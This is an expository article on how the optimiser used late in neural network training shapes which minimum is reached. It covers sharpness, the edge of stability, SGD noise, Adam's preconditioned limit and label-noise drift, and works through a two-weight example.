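# How the optimiser used at the end of neural network training shapes the final solution

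## Optimisers, minima and the end of training

The implicit bias of an optimisation algorithm is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It matters for neural networks because a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the resulting networks can behave quite differently on new data. Much of the research is about which solutions an algorithm tends to reach. A narrower and less settled question is whether the optimiser used at the end of training shapes the final network, or whether the early part of training has already fixed the outcome.

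A neural network computes a function that depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. For each training example, a loss measures how far the network's output is from the target, and the training loss L(θ) is the average over all the examples. Training starts from random weights and lowers L step by step. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of increasing loss, so an optimiser moves the weights roughly the opposite way, with the size of the move scaled by the learning rate η. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so in practice an optimiser uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples. The difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient is called gradient noise. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

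### Many ways to fit the same data

Suppose a network has n weights and must match d target numbers exactly, with n larger than d. Each target gives one equation, which typically removes one dimension from the set of weight settings that fit, leaving n − d. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves a version of this for networks built from smooth functions. After at most an arbitrarily small change to the targets, the weight settings with zero loss, if there are any, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d.

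The smallest useful example has two weights, u and v, and computes f(x) = uvx. Give it one data point, input 1 and target 1, and the loss is

L(u,v) = ½(uv − 1)².

If a model has two weights, u and v, and the only condition for a perfect fit is uv = 1, the perfect fits form a curve. The points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both lie on it.

Theorists usually also assume that the perfect fits form one connected set, which the counting argument does not establish. Even the two-weight curve has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that widening a network beyond the minimum width it needs yields a connected manifold of global minima, but also cites a construction with finite data whose global minima are isolated points. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu,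 2025) assumes a smooth manifold, and motivates the assumption with experiments that found low-loss paths between solutions. From here on, "the minimiser set" means such a connected set of lowest-loss weights. In the two-weight example, it is the positive branch.

The training loss is the same everywhere on this set, so it cannot explain why a run ends at one particular point. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the preference to four things: the algorithm, the initial weights, the way the weights enter the function, and the path training takes. The optimiser is only part of that list, so isolating its effect in an experiment requires holding the rest fixed. This leaves open what decides which solution training reaches, and when in training it is decided.

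Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, criticise the field for judging optimisers almost entirely by speed. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digit images in sequence, from the same initial weights each time. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes in different weights interact, produced lower-dimensional internal representations than SGD or AdamW. This suggests that the choice of optimiser affects the solution, but they tuned each optimiser separately and used test error to decide when to stop, so the training losses may have differed. They stress the importance of a short initial stage in which training jumps between low-loss regions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, changed the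 optimiser near the end of image training and conjecture that the late stage matters more.

### The update rules

In the table, g(θ) is the gradient on the current batch and the arrow means "becomes".

| Optimiser | One step | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) | Step downhill on the loss over the whole training set. |
| SGD (stochastic gradient descent) | θ ← θ − ηg(θ) | Do the same with the gradient of one random batch. |
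| Adam | θ ← θ − ηm/(√s + ε) | Average the recent gradients (m) and divide each weight's step by the typical size of its own gradient (√s). |
| Muon | W ← W − η Orth(B) | Accumulate the gradients of a weight matrix W into a momentum matrix B, and step against the orthogonal matrix nearest to B. |
| SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) | θ ← θ − ηg(θ + ρg(θ)/‖g(θ)‖) | Move a distance ρ uphill, take the gradient there, and apply it at the original point. |

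Adam's ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual variant for language models, also applies weight decay, shrinking every weight slightly at each step. SAM is derived from a different objective, the worst loss within distance ρ of the current weights. The rule in the table minimises this objective approximately, which takes less compute than minimising it exactly but still needs two gradients per step instead of one.

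A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches different directions. In Muon, Orth(B) keeps the directions of B and sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so a direction in which the gradients were weak gets as large a step as one in which they were strong. Implementations approximate this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. PyTorch's *Muon* documentation restricts the method to the weight matrices of hidden layers and recommends a standard optimiser such as AdamW for everything else, so a "Muon" run actually uses a mixture of optimisers. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 all used Muon for pretraining.

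Shi and colleagues' experiments also show why equal loss matters when comparing optimisers' implicit bias. On a language model with 350 million weights, AdamW reached a validation perplexity of 17.02 and Muon 16.04 on the same amount of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. The gap is a good reason to use Muon, but it is poor evidence about implicit bias because the two runs did not end at equal loss.

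In the two-weight example, gradient descent and Adam can start from the same point and reach different solutions with zero loss. At the starting point (4, 0.5), uv = 2 and the gradient is (0.5, 4), so gradient descent's first step moves v eight times as far as u. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps u² − v² constant and meets the curve near (3.98, 0.25). *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses this known conservation property as a starting point. An idealised Adam, with no memory of earlier gradients and a negligible ε, divides each gradient component by its own size. It therefore moves both weights equally, keeps u − v constant and meets the curve near (3.77, 0.27).

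Step size also matters. Hofmann shows that each step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². With η = 0.1, the first step from (4, 0.5) reduces u² − v² from 15.75 to 15.59. The change shrinks as uv approaches 1 and is zero on the curve uv = 1, where the gradient is zero. In this example, the path to the minimiser set therefore determines which minimiser small-step training reaches. After that, the optimiser can influence the solution only if the weights are kept moving by gradient noise (which a single data point cannot supply), SAM's displaced gradient, or a learning rate too large for the weights to settle at that minimiser.

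### Measuring sharpness

The two end points differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes this. A small move of length r from a minimum along an eigenvector of H raises the loss by about ½λr², where λ is the matching eigenvalue. In Cooper's setting, the Hessian at a typical zero-loss point has d positive eigenvalues and n − d equal to zero. The zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the minimiser set, where the loss stays at zero.

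*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) has the Hessian of the two-weight example written out. On the curve its diagonal entries are v² and u², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. The determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, and the other must equal the sum of the diagonal,

λ = u² + v².

The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 16 + 0.0625, or about 16.06, at (4, 0.25), so two perfect fits differ about eightfold in sharpness. A move of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss to about 0.011 from the first point and to about 0.081 from the second. Gan (2026) points out in *Product-Stability* that making one weight larger and the other smaller along the curve increases the sharpness without limit.

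All these minima compute the same function, f(x) = x, so the example cannot show that flat minima predict better. It is still useful for studying which minimum an optimiser reaches.

This example also shows that which optimiser finds the flatter minimum can depend on the starting point, so a comparison from a single start is not enough to rank them. From (4, 0.5), gradient descent with tiny steps ended at sharpness 15.9 and the simplified Adam at 14.3. From (4, 0.1), on the other side of the curve, gradient descent ended at the flatter minimum, with sharpness 16.1 against 17.2 for the simplified Adam.

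With more weights, the Hessian has many nonzero eigenvalues, and researchers summarise them as one number in different ways. The largest eigenvalue gives the rise in loss in the worst direction. The trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, determines the average rise when every weight is randomly disturbed by a small amount. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it depends mostly on the large ones, but the rest still contribute. In the two-weight example, all three equal u² + v² on the curve because there is only one nonzero eigenvalue.

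These measures of sharpness can disagree. Suppose the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 at one minimum and three nonzero eigenvalues of 5 at another. The first minimum has the higher largest eigenvalue (10 against 5) and Frobenius norm (10 against 8.7), but the second has the higher trace (15 against 10). *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows a similar disagreement in networks that multiply several weight matrices together. The flattest minima by a scaled version of the trace are those whose factors have equal Frobenius norms, but minima can be flattest by the largest eigenvalue without this balance. A claim that an optimiser "finds flatter minima" should therefore name the measure. Here, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue unless another measure is named.

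### Two meanings of "late"

In theoretical work and much of the work on image classifiers, the late phase is when the weights are already close to the set of minimisers. In one typical run, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and changed the optimiser at epoch 175. Their footnote defines "late in training" as the phase when optimisation is "nearing the late stages of training", which doesn't specify exactly when the phase begins.

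In the theoretical analysis by Li and colleagues, an optimiser takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the set of minimisers, where η is the learning rate, and then moves along that set over on the order of 1/η² steps. For η = 0.001, that means thousands of steps to reach the set and millions moving along it, ignoring constants. The late phase of training, after the optimiser reaches the set, can therefore take up nearly the whole run.

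Language models rarely get close to zero training loss, because they usually see most of their data only once and nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The counting argument also fails for them. Shi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and 33 trillion training tokens, about twenty tokens per weight, so there are far more equations than unknowns. Some freedom remains, because a network can contain pairs of weights like u and v, where one can grow as the other shrinks without changing the output. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that language-model training runs along a valley with many low-loss solutions at the bottom. But for these models, "late" usually means the last part of the schedule, when the learning rate is falling.

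A result about training after the loss is near zero may not hold for the final steps of a run, and vice versa. A theorem about slow movement along a zero-loss set does not apply to a language model with a loss of 3, and an experiment on that model's final steps does not test the theorem. Image training runs often lower the learning rate in the final epochs, when the loss is already near zero, which makes it harder to tell which of the two conditions produced an effect.

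### Learning-rate schedules

Most schedules open with a warmup, a short rise from near zero to a peak rate P. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) credits the warmup with letting the model tolerate a higher peak. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate all the way to the end:

η = ½P(1 + cos πs),

where s runs from 0 at the end of warmup to 1 at the end of training. This version finishes at zero, which *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes as a frequent choice; *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) gives a tenth of the peak as the usual floor in language-model pretraining.

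To use the formula, developers must know the length of the run in advance. If they extend training past the end of the curve, they get a worse model than if they had planned the longer run from the start, according to the cooldown study. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the rise of the warmup-stable-decay schedule to this inflexibility. In this schedule, the learning rate stays at its peak after warmup, for weeks or even months in large runs, and falls only in a final decay phase.

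This flexibility need not increase the loss. In a test for the small language model *IMU-1* (2026), a cosine schedule and a warmup-stable-decay schedule with the last 20% given to decay both reached a training loss of 3.125. A 30% decay gave 3.172, and a 10% decay gave 3.234, which is worse than the 3.188 from the stable phase without any decay. The explanation given, that a short decay leaves the model undertrained, does not account for a result worse than no decay. The stable phase also ran at 55% of the cosine schedule's peak learning rate, so the test varied the peak rate as well as the shape of the schedule.

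The late phase of training is easier to isolate with a warmup-stable-decay schedule than with a cosine schedule. After 80% of the post-warmup steps, the learning rate in a cosine schedule that ends at zero is already below a tenth of its peak, and no single step marks where the late phase began. A warmup-stable-decay run with a 20% decay is just starting to lower its rate at that point. *WSM* (2025) points out that developers can try several decays from the same stable-phase endpoint. These runs share all their training before the branch, so differences between the final models must come from what happened after it.

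## Which minima an optimiser can stay at

An optimiser may be unable to stay at a minimum even if that minimum fits the training data perfectly. If the loss around the minimum rises too steeply for the learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the weights move away. This instability rules out part of the minimiser set, and the size of that part depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size. Here, the late phase means the time when the weights are close to the minimiser set, whatever the learning-rate schedule.

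### The limit for gradient descent

Suppose the loss is ½ax², with its minimum at x = 0 and curvature a. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

Every step multiplies x by the same number. If ηa is below 1, x approaches zero from one side. If ηa lies between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so x jumps across the minimum each time and lands a little closer. Above 2 it lands further away each time. Gradient descent can therefore stay at the minimum only if

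a < 2/η.

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue determines whether gradient descent converges. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic bowl whose Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is 22.2, and gradient descent converges. At η = 0.11 the limit is 18.2, and gradient descent diverges along the steep direction while converging along the flat one.

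In the two-weight example, the minimum at (4, 0.25) has sharpness 16.06. Gradient descent can stay there at η = 0.1, where the sharpness limit is 20, but not at η = 0.2, where the limit is 10. At η = 0.2 it can still stay at (1, 1), which has sharpness 2. If gradient descent starts near the sharper minimum, at (4, 0.26), the initial error uv − 1 is 0.04. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the error by about −0.61, so the error shrinks towards zero. With η = 0.2, the multiplier is about −2.21, so the error grows in magnitude, from 0.04 to −0.09, 0.20, −0.43 and so on.

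This growth stops after seven steps, when the loss has climbed from 0.0008 to about 17. On the eighth step the weights land in a much flatter region, and they settle near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is 2.4. The sharpness drops because u² − v² shrinks at every step. Large errors shrink it quickly, which brings the two weights closer in size, and the sharpness is low when the weights are similar.

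The run ended at a sharpness far below the limit of 10. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that this gap is common in simple problems like matrix factorisation, whereas deep networks tend to finish just below 2/η. Something must be raising the sharpness of deep networks.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

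Cohen, Kaur and colleagues called this push progressive sharpening. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with the full gradient and a learning rate of 2/600, low enough that the sharpness never reached the limit of 600. The sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. In a VGG network (a standard image classifier), it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas at a learning rate of 0.16 it finished in 329 steps.

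In practice, the sharpness reaches the limit. When Cohen and colleagues trained the small network at η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss spiked. The loss then began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of the run. This regime, called the edge of stability, also appeared in other architectures, including a small language model. It appeared with momentum too, which raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η for the common Polyak form with momentum β, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9.

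In the experiment most relevant to the late phase, the learning rate was lowered from η = 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only near the new limit of 300. Whatever drives progressive sharpening had still been active before the cut, but the larger learning rate had kept the sharpness from rising further.

Very wide networks, shallow networks and networks trained on easy tasks sharpen less. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the sharpness typically falls at the end of training, because the second derivatives of the loss become small once the network classifies its examples by a wide margin. Progressive sharpening remains unexplained.

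### Why the weights do not diverge

On a quadratic, a sharpness above 2/η means divergence. Real losses have curvature that changes from place to place, and this turns out to be enough to save the run. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with two weights, x and y, and the loss

½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y),

where ε is small. Without the second term, every point with x = 0 and y > 0 is a minimum, and its sharpness is y. The second term tilts the floor of this valley so that gradient descent drifts towards larger y, a simple form of progressive sharpening. The update for y is

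y ← y + η(ε − ½x²).

While x is tiny, y rises by ηε per step. Once y passes 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. When x² exceeds 2ε, y starts to fall. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle starts again. In Berthier's run with η = 0.3, the cycles die down and y settles at 2/η, or about 6.7.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism for a general loss, building on earlier work by Damian and colleagues. When the weights are a distance x from their average position along the steepest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so it lowers the sharpness as a side effect of oscillating. Because the term depends on x², the effects of swings to the two sides add up instead of cancelling.

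The fine detail of these oscillations is hard to predict, often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues average over it and derive a smooth path, the central flow:

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while the sharpness is below the limit. At the limit, σ² is exactly large enough to cancel progressive sharpening (σ² = 2ε in Berthier's example). The weights then follow the downhill direction minus the part that would raise the sharpness.

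The central flow adds to the plain limit by describing where training goes after reaching it. The learning rate sets both how fast the weights move and the region they move in, where sharpness is at most 2/η. The central flow's predictions hold up well in experiments. In a vision transformer trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while the path predicted without oscillations drifted off. The central flow is less accurate at large learning rates and after big spikes in the loss, and its errors build up more often with cross-entropy. Its derivation is informal and covers only full-gradient training.

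Berthier derives the central flow as a limit in which the valley walls are very steep compared with the slope of the floor. In this limit, the weights slide along the floor and stay where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This derivation is also formal, not a proof. It assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable part of the valley, and Berthier notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples where the path does not.

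### Adam's limit is on a different quantity

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, √s, so the ordinary Hessian no longer determines whether a step overshoots. The matrix that does is the preconditioned Hessian: H with each row divided by √s + ε for the corresponding weight (this ε is Adam's small constant). *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) repeats the quadratic argument with this matrix and adds the effect of averaging past gradients. If β₁ is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian must stay below

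(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

which is 38/η at the usual β₁ = 0.9. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) reaches Adam's condition by the same route.

In full-gradient experiments, *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that the preconditioned sharpness settled at this value. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because Adam adjusted √s to compensate. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the oscillations of RMSProp, which is Adam without the averaging of gradients, still steer it towards lower curvature. But Adam has no fixed upper limit on the ordinary sharpness comparable to 2/η.

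In the two-weight example, the gradient near a minimum is (uv − 1) times (v, u). If the error uv − 1 has recently had a typical size c, then √s is about cv for the first weight and cu for the second. Ignoring Adam's small constant, the preconditioned Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, (u + v)/c, which is 4.25/c at (4, 0.25) and 2/c at (1, 1). The preconditioned sharpness relevant to Adam therefore differs only about twofold between these points, while the ordinary sharpness relevant to gradient descent differs eightfold. Because the preconditioned sharpness grows as the errors shrink, Adam cannot come fully to rest at either minimum with a fixed learning rate. Whether a minimum is too sharp for Adam thus depends on the recent gradients as well as on the minimum.

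### Noise from small batches

With random batches, each step uses a slightly different loss, so a minimum that is stable for the average loss can be unstable for the sequence of batches.

The two-weight example needs a second data point to show this. Suppose the inputs are 0 and √2, and the targets equal the inputs. The function f(x) = uvx fits both points when uv = 1, and the average loss is still ½(uv − 1)², so the minima, their sharpness and gradient descent's limit are unchanged. With a batch size of one, half of SGD's steps draw the input 0 and change nothing. Near a minimum with sharpness λ, the other half multiply the error by 1 − 2ηλ. At (4, 0.25) with η = 0.1, this factor is −2.21, so the squared error grows on average by a factor of (1 + 4.9)/2, or about 2.9, per step, and SGD cannot stay at this minimum even though gradient descent could. SGD can stay only where λ is at most 1/η,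 which is 10 here, half of gradient descent's limit.

This results from two properties of gradient noise. Under squared loss, the gradient from one example is the error on that example times the gradient of the network's output, ∇f. At a perfect fit all the errors are zero, so the noise vanishes, and it grows with the loss as the weights move away. At zero loss, the Hessian H also equals G, the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, so a direction in which the outputs change quickly is both steep and noisy.

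If the two effects lined up perfectly, the covariance matrix of the single-example noise, Σ, would equal 2LG. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, assume much less. They require only that the alignment

tr(ΣG) / (2L‖G‖_F²)

never fall below some positive constant γ. The numerator adds up the noise in each direction, weighted by steepness. The denominator is what it would be if Σ were exactly 2LG, so perfect alignment gives 1.

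The bound then takes two lines. On the quadratic approximation around a minimum, noise alone makes the expected loss after one step at least (η²/2B) tr(HΣ), where B is the batch size. By the alignment assumption, this is at least

(η²γ‖H‖_F²/B) × the current loss.

If the factor in brackets exceeds 1, the expected loss grows by at least that factor at every step, which is exponential growth. SGD can therefore stay only at minima with

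‖H‖_F² ≤ B/(η²γ).

SAM's displaced gradient makes the condition stricter still, as Zhou and colleagues prove for a simplified version of SAM.

In the example with two data points, γ is 1 and ‖H‖_F equals the sharpness. If SGD draws its batches with replacement, the exact limit on the sharpness is 2/(η(1 + 1/B)). At η = 0.1 the two compare as follows.

| Batch size | Exact limit on sharpness | Bound from Wu and colleagues |
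|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 20 |
| 16 | 18.8 | 40 |
| Full gradient | 20 | none |

The bound is exact for a batch of one. It loosens as the batch grows, because the derivation ignores the contribution of the average gradient, and by a batch of 16 it is weaker than gradient descent's limit. In a large network, the bound can still be useful at such batch sizes because it restricts all the eigenvalues together. For example, with γ = 1 and a batch of 128, at most 32 eigenvalues can equal 2/η at once, while gradient descent's condition alone would allow all of them to.

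Which minima an optimiser can stay at depends on the direction of the noise as well as its size. Wu and colleagues compare aligned noise with noise of the same total variance spread evenly over all the weights. Most of the even noise falls in flat directions, where it hardly changes the loss, so it restricts the optimiser less as the network gets bigger. The bound for aligned noise does not depend on the number of weights.

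### Two accounts of escape

An older explanation of why SGD leaves sharp minima, borrowed from physics, treats the weights as a particle shaken by heat in a basin, with a ridge between it and other basins. The temperature T is proportional to η/B, since larger steps and smaller batches both increase the shaking. Occasionally, a run of random kicks carries the particle over the ridge. If the ridge has height ΔL and T stays constant, the typical waiting time grows in proportion to exp(ΔL/T). This factor is about 22,000 when ΔL is ten times T, and about 485 million when ΔL is twenty times T.

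Wu and colleagues argue that this is far too slow to match what SGD does. They trained several networks with gradient descent until it had nearly converged, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. Gradient descent was stable at these minima, so any escape had to come from the noise. SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. They also saw exponential escape in larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-110.

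Wu and colleagues attribute escape to feedback between loss and noise rather than to a chance series of random steps. A random step raises the loss, which increases the noise, which raises the loss further. The time to escape depends only on the logarithm of how far the loss has to climb. In the example above, the loss rises from 0.0008 to 1 in about seven steps, growing by a factor of 2.9 per step. Wu and colleagues also prove that this feedback is necessary. If the noise has bounded size and gradient descent is stable, the expected loss on the quadratic approximation can rise at most linearly with time.

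Escape in this sense need not lead to another basin. Zhou and colleagues point to evidence that valleys in neural network losses are sub-quadratic, meaning that the curvature decreases further up the walls. Weights that leave a sharp minimum then reach regions flat enough for training to be stable at the current learning rate, and can descend elsewhere in the same valley. Zhou and colleagues prove that the weights stay in the valley only for the case of a single weight trained by SAM with the full gradient, so the claim rests on experiments for real networks. Still, it is more plausible that the weights stay in the valley late in training, because instability can move them to a flatter part of the low-loss region they have already reached, whereas crossing a ridge would mean leaving that region.

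The accounts also make different predictions about doubling both the learning rate and the batch size. The temperature η/B stays the same, so the first account predicts no change in how readily SGD escapes. The stability bound depends on B/η², which halves, so the largest permitted ‖H‖_F falls by about 30%. The accounts are compatible, though, because noise could occasionally carry the weights over a low ridge between two stable minima.

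### How far the assumptions hold

The alignment assumption has the best support. Wu and colleagues prove it for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, and for one kind of model with fixed random features. It also held throughout training in the nonlinear networks they measured. For a convolutional network, the alignment fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as they enlarged the model more than a hundredfold. When they trained VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 without explicit regularisation, the final Hessians satisfied the bound, and those of VGG-16 and VGG-19 were close to it.

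The quadratic approximation is reliable only near a minimum. Wu and colleagues define stability by the loss rather than by distance from the minimum, so drifting along the set of minimisers does not count as instability. But the approximation cannot describe where the weights go after they leave the minimum. In their experiments, the exponential growth continued into regions of high loss, where the theorem does not apply, and they do not explain why.

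Squared loss is the most restrictive assumption, because it supplies both the perfect fit at which the noise vanishes and the simple form of the noise around it. Language models do not reach such a fit, so they have no noise-free minimum for the theorem to classify. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) say in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that there is no definitive proof that language models train at an edge of stability, since these models use random batches, usually see their data once and train with adaptive optimisers. They add, however, that several studies have found that lowering the learning rate raises the models' sharpness.

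### The edge of stability with small batches

Most training happens away from any minimum, so it is worth asking what replaces the 2/η rule there when the batches are small. The full-batch sharpness is a poor guide because, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains, each step responds to the slopes and curvature of its own batch. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose batch sharpness instead:

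E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²],

where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of one batch and E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature that SGD meets along the directions in which it steps. In the example with two data points and a batch of one, it equals 2λ near a minimum, so it reaches 2/η exactly when λ reaches SGD's true limit of 1/η.

They trained three kinds of network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while full-batch sharpness levelled off below that, at lower values for smaller batches. An intervention gives better evidence that stability depends on batch sharpness. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size in the middle of a run, the loss spiked and full-batch sharpness fell, even though it had been below both the old and the new value of 2/η. If stability depended on full-batch sharpness, neither change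 should have had this effect. An oscillating loss is weaker evidence, because batch noise makes SGD oscillate even where the curvature does not make it unstable.

Why the full-batch sharpness settles lower is less clear. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend the self-correcting cycle to noisy gradients. In Berthier's example, y stops rising when the average of x² reaches 2ε. If noise supplies some of that movement, less has to come from instability, and the balance falls below 2/η. They derive a gap of

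ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is the variance of the noise along the steepest direction, α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of the part of ∇S at right angles to that direction. In a fully connected network at η = 0.01, the sharpness settled at 190.8 with batches of 50, against 207.8 with the full gradient. In a convolutional network the figures were about 131 and 202.

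The formula predicts that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/B. Liao and colleagues measured a somewhat steeper decline, with an exponent of −1.27, across five batch sizes in one network. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across several architectures and learning rates. When they added artificial noise to the full gradient, it did not lower the sharpness the way small batches did, even when it had the same covariance as SGD's noise. This counts against the formula, in which only the variance of the noise distinguishes SGD from gradient descent. Liao and colleagues could not reliably test the absolute size of the gap, because it is sensitive to how one measures α. Smaller batches lowered the sharpness in both sets of experiments, but the formula for how much needs more testing.

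### Many permitted minima remain

These conditions all exclude some minima, but they do not determine which of the remaining ones training reaches. For gradient descent at η = 0.1 in the two-weight example, every point on the curve with u between about 0.22 and 4.47 is stable. Doubling the learning rate narrows the range to between 0.32 and 3.15, which still leaves a continuum of solutions. The one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the path.

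In deep networks, progressive sharpening pushes the weights to the boundary of the permitted region. This narrows the choice of minima, but many different weight settings lie on that boundary. With small batches, even the final sharpness can differ between runs that end with the same learning rate and batch size, because it depends on earlier training. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate partway through training, the full-batch sharpness rose, as in the full-gradient experiment, but it levelled off below the value it reached when they used the smaller learning rate from the start.

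## Drift along the minima once the loss is near zero

The stability limits allow a continuum of minima, and an optimiser that has reached one can move to another. Noise pushes the weights off the set of minima and the gradient pulls them back, but to a slightly different point. These small differences add up to a slow drift along the set. Here, the late phase means the period when the weights are close to the set, and the learning rate is constant unless stated otherwise.

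### How random noise produces steady movement

The two-weight example has a single data point, so SGD has no gradient noise. Suppose we add label noise, so that each step shifts the target by a fresh random number δ, equal to σ or −σ with equal probability. This changes the error from uv − 1 to e = uv − 1 − δ, and each step now multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²e². The sign of δ doesn't matter, because this factor depends only on e². On average e² stays above σ², so u² − v² keeps shrinking by a factor of at most 1 − η²σ² per step. On the positive branch of uv = 1, u² − v² is zero only at (1, 1), the flattest minimum, so the weights drift there from (4, 0.25).

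With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the weights drift roughly as follows. The listed values are where training would settle if the noise stopped.

| Steps | Weights | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0.25) | 16.06 |
| 40,000 | (2.4, 0.42) | 5.9 |
| 80,000 | (1.56, 0.64) | 2.8 |
| 160,000 | (1.07, 0.94) | 2.02 |

When noise displaces a large network's weights by x along a direction with curvature λ, the gradient gains an extra term, ½x²∇λ, which makes the weights drift along the minima. The same term lowers the sharpness at the edge of stability, where the displacement comes from oscillation instead.

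With a batch size of one, label noise perturbs the weights along each eigenvector of H with a variance proportional to its eigenvalue λ. The pull back towards the set of minima is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels, and the average of x², the squared displacement from the set, settles near ησ²/2 in every steep direction. Summing ½x²∇λ over these directions gives ¼ησ²∇tr(H). Each step therefore moves the weights along the set by about ¼η²σ² times the gradient of tr(H), in the direction that lowers the trace.

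The drift per step scales with η², where η is the learning rate, so moving along the set of minima takes about 1/η² steps, while reaching it takes about 1/η. At η = 0.01, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 steps. Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the approach ten times slower and the drift a hundred times slower.

### From a local argument to an equation for the drift

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, first identified the quantity that label noise lowers. It is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, summed over the training examples, and at a perfect fit it is proportional to tr(H). Their result covers networks of any shape trained with squared loss, near weights with zero training error. The proof follows the weights for only about η^−1.6 steps, during which the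 trace is guaranteed to fall by an amount of order η^0.4, which shrinks to zero as η does. For η = 0.01, that is about 1,600 steps and a fall of order 0.16.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many such local arguments end to end. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

L + (ησ²/B)R, with R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2),

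where B is the batch size and the sum runs over the eigenvalues λᵢ of H. For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. As η approaches the stability limit, R depends increasingly on the largest eigenvalue, so the learning rate affects which minimum has the lower penalty as well as how strong the penalty is. Take the earlier pair of minima, one with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 and the other with three of 5. At η = 0.01, R is 2.6 for the first and 3.8 for the second. At η = 0.19, it is 7.9 for the first and 5.1 for the second, so the preference reverses.

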